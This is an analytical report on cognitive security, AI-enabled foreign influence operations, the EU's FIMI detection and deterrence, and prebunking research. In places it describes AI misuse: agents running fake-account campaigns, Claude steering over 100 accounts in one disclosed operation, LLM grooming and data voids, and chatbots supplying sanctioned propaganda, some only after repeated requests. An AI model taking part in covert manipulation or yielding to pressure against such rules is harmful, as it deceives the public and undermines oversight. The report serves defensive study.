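# Cognitive security, foreign information manipulation and the defence against AI-enabled influence operations

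## What is cognitive security, and what does AI change?

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target population believes or does, usually by people who hide who they are. Governments run such operations, as do companies that sell them as a service. Their usual tools are fake social media accounts, websites that imitate news outlets, and paid advertisements. Much of what they spread is disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread to deceive, but they also promote genuine articles that suit them. In the past few years they have also started using generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request.

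Influence operations that produce a lot of content do not necessarily reach many people or change the minds of those they reach. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large campaign of fake accounts on Twitter. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite researchers who found that one per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to that campaign, and who detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which is harder to measure.

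There are several defences against such campaigns. The European Union tracks manipulative behaviour, some psychologists try to inoculate people against manipulation before they encounter it, and Taiwan has built a public response. Cognitive security, the broadest of these ideas, means protecting the beliefs and decisions of large groups of people from manipulation, as distinct from protecting their computers.

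### Waltzman's idea

Rand Waltzman made the case for cognitive security in a September 2015 article, *Weaponization of the Information Environment*, which the Information Professionals Association has republished. He had recently finished running a large research programme on social media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In April 2017, by then at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, he presented the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in written testimony, *The Weaponization of Information*.

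He claimed that the internet had changed influence in three ways. Anyone could now attempt it, whereas reaching a mass audience had once cost more than most groups could afford. Its results could be measured using social media data on how individuals and crowds respond. It was also easier to conceal, since the source might be an anonymous stranger or even the design of a web page.

Computer security already used the term "social engineering" for tricking people, as when a caller talks an employee into giving up a password. Waltzman distinguished cognitive security from social engineering in three ways. Cognitive security deals with biases that large groups share, rather than the deception of a few individuals. The goal of an influence operation is the changed belief or behaviour itself, not access to a computer. He also wanted the new field to rest on formal models and measurement, whereas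 discussion of social engineering had been mostly qualitative.

In his spoken remarks to the senators, published as *Opening Statement of Rand Waltzman*, he illustrated the difference by comparing a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overloads a server with empty messages, with a case from Russia in 2011. Protesters there planned to coordinate a demonstration on Twitter under the tag #Triumfalnaya. Pro-government forces used automated tools to post ten junk messages a second under the same tag. Twitter's servers coped easily, but the protesters could no longer find their instructions.

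He bases most of his argument on two other cases. In April 2013 a group hijacked the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, and posted that there had been two explosions in the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. The stock market lost roughly $136 billion in value and regained it, all within about five minutes. The attackers needed technical skill to take over the account, but the damage came from their understanding of how traders would react to news from that source.

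The second case needed no technical skill. In India in September 2013, a Hindu girl complained that a Muslim boy had verbally abused her. Her brother and cousin reportedly killed him, and clashes broke out between the two communities. Somebody then posted a video of a mob beating two men to death, with a caption identifying the victims as Hindu and the mob as Muslim. Rumours spread that the victims were the girl's brother and cousin. The video was real, but it showed other men in another country. The government needed 13,000 troops to end the violence.

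Waltzman called both incidents cognitive hacking. He argued that they worked because the falsehood spread quickly and because the people behind it had correctly judged a "cognitive vulnerability", something the audience was ready to believe because of existing fears. The market fall is the stronger evidence of an effect because it has an obvious trigger and a known size, though it lasted only minutes. In India people were already fighting when the video appeared, so how much of the violence it caused is unknown.

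### The six steps, and who performs them now

Both incidents were single strikes. For a sustained campaign against a population, Waltzman gave the Senate a model in six steps:

1. Divide the population into communities, by interests, politics, needs or worries.
2. Find out who in each community is most susceptible to which kinds of message.
3. Work out how people in each community communicate and how ideas move among them.
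4. Identify the narratives that dominate the conversation there.
5. Use all of this to design and push a narrative that can displace an unfavourable one.
6. Monitor the response continuously and adjust in real time.

Waltzman said that software in 2017 could already support every one of these steps at scale, but could not fully automate the use of psychological findings. His RAND colleagues Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews had collected several such findings: people take shortcuts when they have too much information, like familiar claims even when they are false, accept statements that come with evidence even when the evidence is false, and find propaganda more credible when it appears objective. A person with good tools could apply these findings by hand, and Waltzman expected automation to come next.

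AI has come furthest in step five. A large language model (LLM), the kind of generative AI that produces text and runs chatbots, can write the same message in many styles for many audiences. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers the networks of fake accounts that the company had recently removed from Facebook and Instagram, and reports that every one of them used generative AI. Some used it only to make profile photographs, while one Russian network gave its invented people matching photographs, videos, biographies and research articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, which hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. These fronts supply the appearance of objectivity from Paul and Matthews's list, and AI has made them easier to produce.

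Generative AI does not seem to lower the quality of propaganda either. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using generative AI. The site then published more articles, and readers in a survey experiment found them no less credible than before.

Steps one to four, which amount to studying the audience, are harder to judge from outside. The most informative source is a set of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In a Lawfare podcast, researchers who had examined the documents described a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the company seems to have used generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The documents show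 what GoLaxy wants to build or sell, but they are poor evidence that its profiles identify the people most open to persuasion, as step two requires.

Step six is partly automated. Meta removed an influence-for-hire network based in Israel that had connected its accounts directly to a commercial AI service. Clusters of automated accounts wrote comments tailored to each post to push the network's main pages higher in people's feeds. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed an operation in which its chatbot Claude also made tactical decisions for more than 100 accounts, which liked, shared or commented on real users' posts. Systems like these can adjust to clicks and replies, but they cannot measure whether a reader's opinion has changed. Waltzman's claim that influence is now measurable therefore holds much better for attention than for belief.

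### Does the writing persuade?

Experiments can measure belief directly. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and compared the participant's preferences before and after. In the United States, the model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who initially opposed the model's candidate shifted by about 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements. David Rand, one of the experimenters, discussed them with two Lawfare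 editors in Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), *Scaling Laws*.

How the models persuaded people matters for Waltzman's prediction. They mostly offered relevant facts and evidence, and made little use of psychological tricks. Some of the claims were wrong, more often when the model argued for the right-wing candidate. Of the findings on Paul and Matthews's list, LLMs may therefore be best at exploiting the simplest one, that people believe claims that come with evidence.

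Such an experiment differs from an influence operation. The participants had agreed to take part, knew that they were talking to an AI and gave it several minutes of attention. They reported a preference, but nobody observed their vote. A fake account commenting under a stranger's post has neither the reader's agreement nor several minutes of their attention, though it may pass as human. DiResta (2026) similarly writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is still in question.

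### Swarms: forecast and observation

The most prominent warning about what comes next is a paper on "malicious AI swarms" that Schroeder and colleagues published in *Science* in January 2026. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own. Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm as a set of these agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared objective while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and work across platforms.

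Older bot networks can be detected because they repeat the same slogan. A swarm, the researchers argue, could join a community, learn its slang and produce what looks like independent agreement. People take cues from what their peers appear to think, so fabricated agreement could shift opinion more than any single argument would. A swarm could also run millions of small experiments on its messages and keep the most effective ones, or flood a journalist with abuse that seems spontaneous.

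Schroeder and colleagues forecast all of these harms, and present them as conditional on how platforms, markets and governments behave. They could document only persuasion in laboratory studies, AI-written propaganda that readers found credible, and deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings that show real people saying or doing what they did not) in several countries' 2024 election campaigns.

In September 2026 the *New York Times* published an investigation, reprinted elsewhere as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that Iranian, Chinese and Israeli groups had built agents on freely downloadable Chinese AI models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts and posted from them. The officials said this was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign. The Iranian accounts posed as residents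 of American cities, and nearly 80,000 people followed them. The officials traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to states and the two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

Yet in October, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and AI to come first, with people supplying judgement and local knowledge. This conflicts less than it seems to with the newspaper's account, whose sources described agents that opened accounts and posted with minimal human interaction, but also called the campaigns crude. Nobody has shown that these agents remembered, adapted and blended into communities, as the definition of a swarm requires.

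There is even less evidence that these operations have an effect. One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, denied running influence campaigns and said it had been doing defensive research. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), its co-founder said that it had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents had little success in boosting engagement. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But real users also hardly engaged with the invented personas of an earlier Iranian network, which Meta removed from Instagram and Facebook, even though about 41,000 accounts followed them, according to The Record.

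Simulations cannot show how real people would respond to an influence campaign. In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) ran artificial campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded changes in the simulated population's beliefs. He had configured those beliefs himself, so the result shows only that the software can run with that many agents. The software may still help to test detectors.

### The centre Waltzman wanted, and what the United States did

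Waltzman proposed a Center for Cognitive Security, a non-profit body outside government that would bring together computer scientists, psychologists, marketers, political campaigners and others. According to Waltzman's written testimony, it would develop policy, set technical goals, work out methods with the people who would use them, draw up a research agenda and train staff. It would also keep a response team to identify influence campaigns and issue warnings. In spoken remarks the same day, however, Waltzman said the centre "would not be operational", which seems to conflict with having a response team.

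He wanted the US government to pay for everything for five years, until industry and private donors could take over. He acknowledged that a centre dependent on government money might look like an arm of the government, and suggested private foundations and international bodies such as the United Nations as alternative funders. The US government does not appear to have funded a centre based on this plan.

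Waltzman has since turned to virtual reality. In *Emerging Cognitive Threats*, Waltzman (2025) argues that emotion is part of all reasoning, so an attacker who can steer emotions can steer decisions, and that virtual reality will offer the best means of doing so. A headset could read eye movements, facial muscles and skin response, and software could adjust the scene until the wearer felt what the attacker wanted. His main evidence comes from experiments at Stanford University, where researchers blended 40 per cent of each participant's facial features into a candidate's photograph. Participants did not notice, and in one experiment voting intentions shifted by 20 per cent. The experiments used still photographs in a mock election, so the step to virtual reality is his extrapolation. The essay also contains almost nothing on the language models that operators have actually adopted.

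The US government built several offices to counter foreign influence and then dismantled them. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation, the successor to its Global Engagement Center. By August Axios reported that the government was retreating from debunking influence campaigns and warning the public about them, just as AI was making the campaigns more effective. Military interest grew, however, and Congress reportedly used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 to order the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare, meaning efforts to gain an advantage by influencing how an opponent's people think and decide.

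### Does cognitive security police thought?

Rubio justified the closure by saying that the office had spent public money on silencing Americans. Whether or not the charge is true, it draws on a serious objection to cognitive security. A state that tries to secure its citizens' thinking has to decide what sound thinking is, watch what people believe and push them towards the approved version, which is hard to distinguish from an influence operation.

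Waltzman's own texts offer some support for the objection. He proposed using the techniques in his six steps for defence, which means dividing one's own population into communities and examining the narratives that spread through them. His "information maps" of a country under attack would cover its media, universities and citizens' groups. In his 2015 article, Waltzman complains of "suffocating constraints" on the government's access to social media data. He meant all this for use against foreign adversaries, but the method itself is not limited to them.

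The best reply is that a defence can target deception and hidden coordination and leave opinions alone. Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for accounts whose activity is too well coordinated to be independent, so that nobody has to decide what is true. Meta says its rule is to remove networks that use false identities to mislead people about who they are, regardless of what they post or whether they are foreign or domestic. The company also reports that behavioural and technical signals still expose networks that use AI, although it can only count the ones it caught.

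Waltzman's cases are a fair test of this reply. The rule covers the Associated Press hack, because the attackers pretended to be someone else. It also covers the flood of junk under #Triumfalnaya, where it would have protected protesters from supporters of their own government. The Indian video is harder. One person could have posted it under their real name, without a network, and a purely behavioural defence would have let it through. To stop it, somebody would have had to judge the caption false. That is a narrow factual question about where and when the video was filmed, far from judging anyone's politics, but it is still a judgement about content.

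The rule can also wrongly flag real protest movements, which coordinate too, often in sudden bursts. Schroeder and colleagues concede that detectors may struggle to tell these movements from swarms. Requiring everyone to prove their identity would expose dissidents who need anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues are most wary of defensive AI that posts its own messages to counter manipulation, since a government could use it to suppress dissent or help incumbents. They would allow it only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and clear labels on everything it posts.

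So the reply succeeds for a limited version of cognitive security, one that targets disguised influence. That version does not cover open persuasion, even by machines. The voters in the *Nature* experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and it still changed some of their minds.

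## How does the EU detect and counter foreign manipulation, and where does AI-generated content fit?

The European Union has built its defence on this limited version, which judges behaviour and tries not to judge opinions. Its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), tracks what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). In its fourth threat report, published in March, the EEAS (2026) defines FIMI as a pattern of behaviour, mostly not illegal, that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Those behind it may be state or non-state actors, or their proxies.

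The definition of FIMI does not depend on whether the content is true. It can cover a foreign company that runs 500 fake accounts all posting the same accurate article, but it does not cover a citizen who posts a falsehood she believes. This gives public authorities some protection against accusations of censorship.

In practice the EEAS cannot leave truth out altogether. It counts statements that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, publishes under its own name as part of Russia's FIMI activity. The EEAS objects that FIMI networks amplify these statements, which is a point about behaviour. It also objects that they contain false or unsubstantiated claims, for instance that the EU and NATO were plotting to destabilise Moldova, Serbia and Georgia, and that is a judgement about content. The EEAS's website EUvsDisinfo also debunks Russian claims directly.

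### From a video to a culprit

Much of the method comes from computer security, where analysts break an attack into standard parts so that different teams can compare their findings. The Storm-1516 operation shows how these parts work together. Before Moldova's 2025 parliamentary election, it produced footage of polling stations, among other things.

Each such video, post or article is an "observable", the smallest unit. Analysts then record the techniques, such as inventing a news outlet to host the video or paying influencers to share it. An incident is a set of observables and techniques that serve a particular aim and are intended to deceive. Several incidents with the same target and a common objective form a campaign, here against President Maia Sandu and her government.

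Storm-1516 used similar websites and helpers against Germany, France and the United States. The EEAS calls such a recurring collection of behaviours, tools and resources an information manipulation set, and presumes that a single actor is behind it, even if that actor is unknown. Defenders can then act against the websites and accounts before they identify the actor, which is the last step. The EEAS describes Storm-1516 as aligned with Russia but has not attributed it to a specific actor. But it names two companies, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, as the operators of Doppelgänger, a set that imitates established news sites.

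The EEAS also uses what it calls the Exposure Matrix to sort channels by their relationship to a state. The shares below cover the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often in the 2025 incidents.

| Class | Relationship to the state | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | A government body's own channel | Russia's foreign ministry | 2.5% |
| State-controlled | A media outlet that the state openly controls | RT, Sputnik | 7% |
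| State-linked | A covert channel that analysts have tied to a state | War on Fakes | 4.5% |
| State-aligned | No established tie, but activity that fits a state's networks | Anonymous Telegram channels | 86% |

Most channels in the matrix therefore fall into a category for those whose owners are unknown. (Elsewhere in the report, the EEAS puts the state-aligned share at 91%, without explaining the difference.) Most incidents are also unattributed. Of the 540 that the EEAS detected in 2025, it attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, but says they show signs of coordination with known Russian or Chinese networks.

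That may well be right, since a competent covert operator would look like this. But the EEAS maps its channels by connecting any two that took part in the same incident. Someone who sincerely admires the Kremlin and regularly reposts RT could therefore be connected too, and the map alone is not enough to tell that person from a paid agent. For about two in three incidents, the EEAS has a suspicion but no attribution, although Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in her foreword to the report that "we know who our enemies are".

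### How much of it is AI?

The EEAS found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents it counted in 2025, up from 41 of 505 in 2024. The share rose from about 8% to 27%, while the number of incidents without AI fell from 464 to 393. Kallas calls the increase exponential, but two years of figures are too few to establish that.

Some of the increase may come from how the EEAS collects its data. It describes the data as a selective sample that leaves out some regions and languages, and warns against treating it as representative. Of the roughly 43,000 observables it recorded, 88% came from X. The EEAS attributes this to the networks of fake accounts there, the ease of creating more, and better access to data than on other platforms. A few heavy users of AI on X can therefore change the total considerably. Operation Overload, which is aligned with Russia, produced more than 700 videos impersonating news organisations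 and other bodies in 2025 and spread them mainly on X. Analysts may also have become better at recognising AI-generated content or more careful about recording it.

The rise is still probably real, given that Meta found generative AI in every network it had recently removed. But 27% is a share of the incidents the EEAS chose to examine, and an incident with one AI-drawn cartoon counts as much as one built around a cloned voice.

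The simplest use of AI is to produce text. Operators use it to write articles for fake news sites, or to translate one template into many languages and publish near-identical posts at the same time. Storm-1516 has rewritten stories from Western outlets as partisan ones. In audio, operators have moved from generic computer voices to copies of real people's voices, which both Storm-1516 and Overload used in 2025. Before the German election, fake Russian accounts shared AI-generated images of Germany overrun by chaos and crime. Spamouflage, a China-aligned network of fake accounts, used AI to make a video in which a dissident appeared to accuse the Spanish government and a human rights group of corruption.

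AI can also disguise where a text comes from. The operators of about a dozen apparently independent websites, known together as Falsos Amigos, used it to paraphrase and translate articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, which they published as their own. They left error messages and AI prompts on the pages, and the file names of some site icons still contained the instructions used to generate them.

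### Does anybody see it?

The evidence supports Kallas's description of mass production "at speed, scale and low cost", but the analysts' findings on audiences are much less alarming. According to the EEAS, much of the AI material in 2025 was poor and drew little engagement from real people. Doppelgänger's helper accounts inflated its view counts without attracting genuine readers. The Falsos Amigos pages on Facebook had thousands of followers but almost no reactions to individual posts.

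Storm-1516 was the only set to generate real engagement and enter public debate. Its content drew between 5,000 and 4 million views. AI does not seem to be the reason, because the EEAS lists Storm-1516's AI videos among those that an average viewer can easily identify as fake. Distribution is a better explanation, since in 2025 the operation relied increasingly on contracted influencers, who have their own audiences.

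ISD's *The consequences are extremely serious* is less reassuring. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that Russian campaigns still reach millions of people despite the sanctions, through proxy websites, bots and local influencers. The two accounts are compatible, because one successful operation can reach millions while most others fail, and many small audiences add up to a large one.

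Neither account measures what people believe. The EEAS counts what operators do and, where it can, how people react, and it complains that most large platforms withhold the data needed to judge the scale of manipulation. The experiments with voters did measure belief, but they tested long conversations rather than posts like these.

### Writing for chatbots

The Russia-aligned network Portal Kombat, also called the Pravda network, published around 10,000 articles a day across 101 websites in 2025. The EEAS suspects it of LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with text so that language models absorb it in training or cite it when they search for an answer. The network may therefore not need human readers. Much of its text comes from elsewhere, including outlets under sanctions. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (April 2026) described how the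 network still carried their material.

In two tests, in June and August 2026, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for content from Russian state outlets that the EU has sanctioned. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and verbatim excerpts without consistently mentioning the sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe initially withheld the content but supplied it after repeated requests. Meta AI refused, which shows that complying with the sanctions is technically possible. These results concern sanctions and reveal little about grooming, because the testers asked for the outlets by name.

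The other test comes closer. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines "data voids", topics that Kremlin-aligned sites write about and mainstream media ignore. GDI, which assesses disinformation risks on news sites, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about such topics. Each model gave 128 answers that concerned contested or false claims, and about 70% of those answers repeated the claim. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it and presented it as true in 28%. For Mistral, the figures were 20% and 48%.

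One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered differently each of the eight times it was asked, from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence.

GDI picked these questions because only one side had written about them, so 70% is close to a worst case and should not be taken as the rate in ordinary use. The result also does not require grooming. Claude's sources for Volnoye were Sputnik and TASS, two long-established state outlets, and a search engine would have had the same problem. The test shows that a model with web access can pick up a claim from a few hostile pages on the day it answers, even if no one has tampered with its training.

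GDI also tested a remedy by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. Yet Claude agreed with the claim about as often either way (10 answers against 13, too few to show a difference). Blocking known sites may not help much if other sites have already copied the text.

### The Deterrence Playbook

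Campaigns are cheap to repeat even when few people read them, so the EEAS's 2026 report proposes a Deterrence Playbook, which aims to make operations so costly and unrewarding that their sponsors reconsider. The playbook divides an operation into three layers. The organisation is the people who plan, pay for and carry out the work, including contractors. The infrastructure is the domains, hosting, accounts and ways to move money that they need. The content is what the public sees.

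Four instruments act on these layers:

- **Sanctions** freeze assets, ban travel and forbid people and companies in the EU to provide money or services. They need the unanimous agreement of the member states. The EU has listed more than 200 people and entities for FIMI under three sanctions regimes.
- **Law enforcement** applies only where somebody has broken a law, which most FIMI does not do. It can be powerful when it does apply. In 2025 European police arrested seven people behind a criminal service responsible for 49 million fake accounts.
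- **Digital regulation** works through the platforms, which can remove accounts, cut off advertising income or stop recommending content. TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 fake accounts around Moldova's election.
- **Resilience** covers public exposure, media literacy and training, and can weaken an operation at every layer.

Because Doppelgänger's operators are known, it can be countered at three levels. At the level of organisation, the EU has sanctioned the two companies behind it. At the level of infrastructure, registrars can suspend the domains that imitate *Der Spiegel*, *Le Point* and *Die Welt*, and platforms can remove the accounts that link to them. At the level of content, researchers and the imitated publications can expose the fakes.

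In 2025 Doppelgänger's activity stayed roughly stable or fell slightly. It used fewer imitation domains and seems to have abandoned its usual methods on Meta's platforms. But it kept using those methods on X, began targeting Hebrew speakers and set up new imitations of Ukrainian news sites. The Social Design Agency also kept running a separate group of invented media brands, which published about 15 articles a week, many of them AI-generated.

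Storm-1516 almost doubled its output in the same year, so keeping Doppelgänger's output level might count as a modest success. But the sponsors may equally have preferred to spend their money elsewhere. Sanctions have evidently not put the company out of business.

By the EEAS's own account, most manipulation operations already attract hardly any genuine interest, yet they continue. This casts doubt on its expectation that sponsors will invest less once manipulation stops delivering influence. Russia has budgeted 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion) for state-controlled media in 2026, 7% more than in 2025. That money also pays for ordinary broadcasting, so it is only a rough indicator, but it does not suggest that small audiences have deterred the government.

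### What EU law adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the main legal basis for the third instrument. It places duties only on the services used in influence operations, not on the people who run the operations. The largest services must assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including risks to elections.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users, is now subject to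 rules on risk assessment, mitigation, independent audits and access to data.

This lets the Commission address both chatbot problems. It could ask OpenAI how ChatGPT handles sanctioned outlets and data voids, and demand changes if the answer is poor. Reporters Without Borders has already called for an investigation.

Enforcement is slow, though. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) of 21 October relays a complaint from the research group AlgorithmWatch that regulators and platforms had stalled its requests for data. The 4 November issue describes the Commission's enforcement of the law as understaffed.

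The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also sets labelling rules for AI-generated content. Developers must mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, and a similar rule covers AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment moved some of the Act's deadlines, so that date may not hold for every system.

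Most of these labels will come from people with nothing to hide. A covert operator has no reason to disclose anything and can run a freely downloadable model without the marking, as the Iranian and Chinese groups described earlier could have done. Even openly placed political advertising often goes unlabelled. After Meta banned political advertisements in the EU, the Romanian group Funky Citizens found 437 advertisements with political content on Facebook pages there, only 21 of which were labelled as political.

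### Predicting Armenia

The EEAS wants to predict influence campaigns so that it can act before they peak. It argues that Russian operations follow a predictable pattern around elections. They attack leading politicians months ahead, inflame domestic disputes during the election campaign, and in the final weeks cast doubt on the vote and encourage people to stay at home.

From this it forecast that Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026 would draw an effort comparable to the one against Moldova. Storm-1516 had begun targeting Armenia in April 2025, fourteen months before the vote. After Moldova voted, Storm-1516 and Overload both turned mostly to Armenia, where they accused Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan of corruption, depravity and serving the West, much as they had accused Sandu.

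The result of Armenia's June election cannot show whether the forecast was good, because the EEAS was predicting how much the operators would do, not how Armenians would vote. A proper check would compare what the two sets aimed at Armenia in the first half of 2026 with their output before Moldova's election. Even a match would reveal little about voters, because much of the 2025 material was in Western European languages and the EEAS concluded that the operators wanted to reach a wider European public.

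### Who may be called a threat?

The definition of FIMI does not exempt the EU's allies. In October 2026 the non-profit EU DisinfoLab held its annual conference in Vilnius, with a panel called "The US as a FIMI threat: recognise, adapt, resist". Shortly before it opened, organisers taped over the logos of three sponsors (the EEAS, Canada and Lithuania), as Jahangir and Fleck (2026) report in *Disinformation Conference in Europe Caught Up in Transatlantic Politics*.

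The US State Department had asked its embassies in several European countries and at the EU to raise concerns and find out whether governments agreed with the description, according to a Politico investigation summarised in Daily Baltic's *US pressure prompts Lithuania, Canada and EU service to drop support* (2026). InternetUA's *ЄС, Канада та Литва відкликали підтримку конференції з дезінформації під тиском США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, adds that the department complained in its cable of a "false equivalence" with Russia and China. It also reports that American officials contacted the French foreign ministry and that France did not withdraw.

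The EEAS gave Jahangir and Fleck a different reason for asking for its logo to be removed, saying that the organisers had framed some discussions in ways that did not match the EU's official positions. Its staff still presented their research at the conference, and it was unclear whether any money had been withdrawn. Euronews' *EU diplomatic arm under fire for bowing to US pressure* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament and campaign groups were angry and argued that the decision undermined the EU's own defence of civil society.

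The EEAS could use its method to assess whether the United States meets the definition. An American official who openly criticises European law is not hiding anything, whereas a covert network of accounts working for Washington would qualify on the same evidence as a Russian one. But the EEAS is a diplomatic service that answers to governments, and it said it withdrew because the discussion departed from their official position.

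## Does prebunking work, and does it work against AI?

Prebunking means warning people about a falsehood or a manipulation technique before they encounter it, whereas debunking means correcting a falsehood afterwards. Because prebunking is aimed at the audience, a government can use it without naming a culprit. Sanctions and public exposure require naming one, which can be diplomatically awkward.

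Most prebunking rests on inoculation theory, which the American psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. He wanted to protect "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone has ever had to defend them, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People who have never heard an objection to a belief have no answer ready when they first hear one. McGuire's remedy, modelled on vaccination, was to expose people to a weakened version of the attack so that they could prepare for the real one.

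An inoculation has three parts:

1. A forewarning tells people that somebody may try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to be on guard.
2. A weakened example shows them what the attempt might look like, in a form too feeble or silly to convince them.
3. A refutation explains what is wrong with the example, so that they have a counterargument ready.

Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, has spent much of his career applying this to online falsehoods. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes an early experiment on climate change. The researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about the subject, gave them facts to answer a piece of misinformation, and then showed them the misinformation. The treatment partly protected them.

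### One claim or a whole technique

The climate experiment prebunked a particular claim, which requires knowing the claim in advance. An operator with a language model can invent new claims faster than anyone can prepare for them. Van der Linden and his colleagues have therefore moved towards prebunking manipulation techniques rather than individual claims. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made videos about five techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. The examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*, are harmless and non-political so that viewers do not feel the video is attacking their side.

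The argument for prebunking is that countless falsehoods rely on the same few manipulation techniques. A headline that blames immigrants for a housing shortage is scapegoating whether a person or a language model wrote it, and someone who has learned to recognise scapegoating from a prebunking video should notice it in a story written after they watched the video.

This works only if the message contains a technique that the reader can see. The models in the *Nature* experiments with voters persuaded people mostly with facts and evidence, and the Falsos Amigos websites published paraphrased news articles. Someone trained to spot scapegoating might find nothing wrong with either. The Indian video that Waltzman described is a classic case of decontextualisation, real material presented in a false context, but a viewer could not have known from the caption that the footage came from another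 country.

### An advertisement on Instagram

In February 2025, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second advertisement to 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). The advertisement warned them about emotional manipulation, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, users saw a one-question quiz that asked them to identify the manipulation in another invented headline by choosing between two answers.

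The quiz drew 806 responses, half of them from people who had seen the video. About 60% of those viewers answered correctly, compared with 38% of the control group, a gap of 21 percentage points. Five months later the researchers ran the quiz again, probably with different people from the same two groups, and found a gap of 22 points (66% to 44%).

A sample of 806 is large enough to establish that the two groups of respondents differed, by about 15 to 28 points after allowing for sampling error. But the groups were selected differently. In the treated group, the researchers sent the quiz only to the 45,285 users who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached, and fewer than 1% of them answered. The control group consisted of users born in April, July or October, whether or not they would have watched that much of it. The treated group may therefore have been more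 interested in the subject to begin with, which may explain some of the 21-point difference.

Even if the video caused the whole gap, the average gain across all 375,597 users would be about 2.6 points, assuming everyone who watched half the video gained 21 points and nobody else gained anything. That is still not bad for an advertisement that cost $8.25 per thousand showings.

The control group's score is also odd because it was below the 50% that random guessing would have produced. Something about the wrong answer must have attracted people, and a different pair of answers might have produced a different gap.

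The five-month result is harder to believe than the first, because most other evidence suggests that the effect fades. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises experiments by Maertens and colleagues, who found that the effect drops fastest in the first few days, although a video still had some effect after 30 days. People who remembered more of the lesson kept more of the protection. A short advertisement about one technique may be easy to remember, which could explain the five-month result. But the number of quiz responses from the treated group fell from 403 to 244, while the control group's rose slightly, so the treated people who still answered may have been unusually keen.

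### Surveys in twelve EU countries

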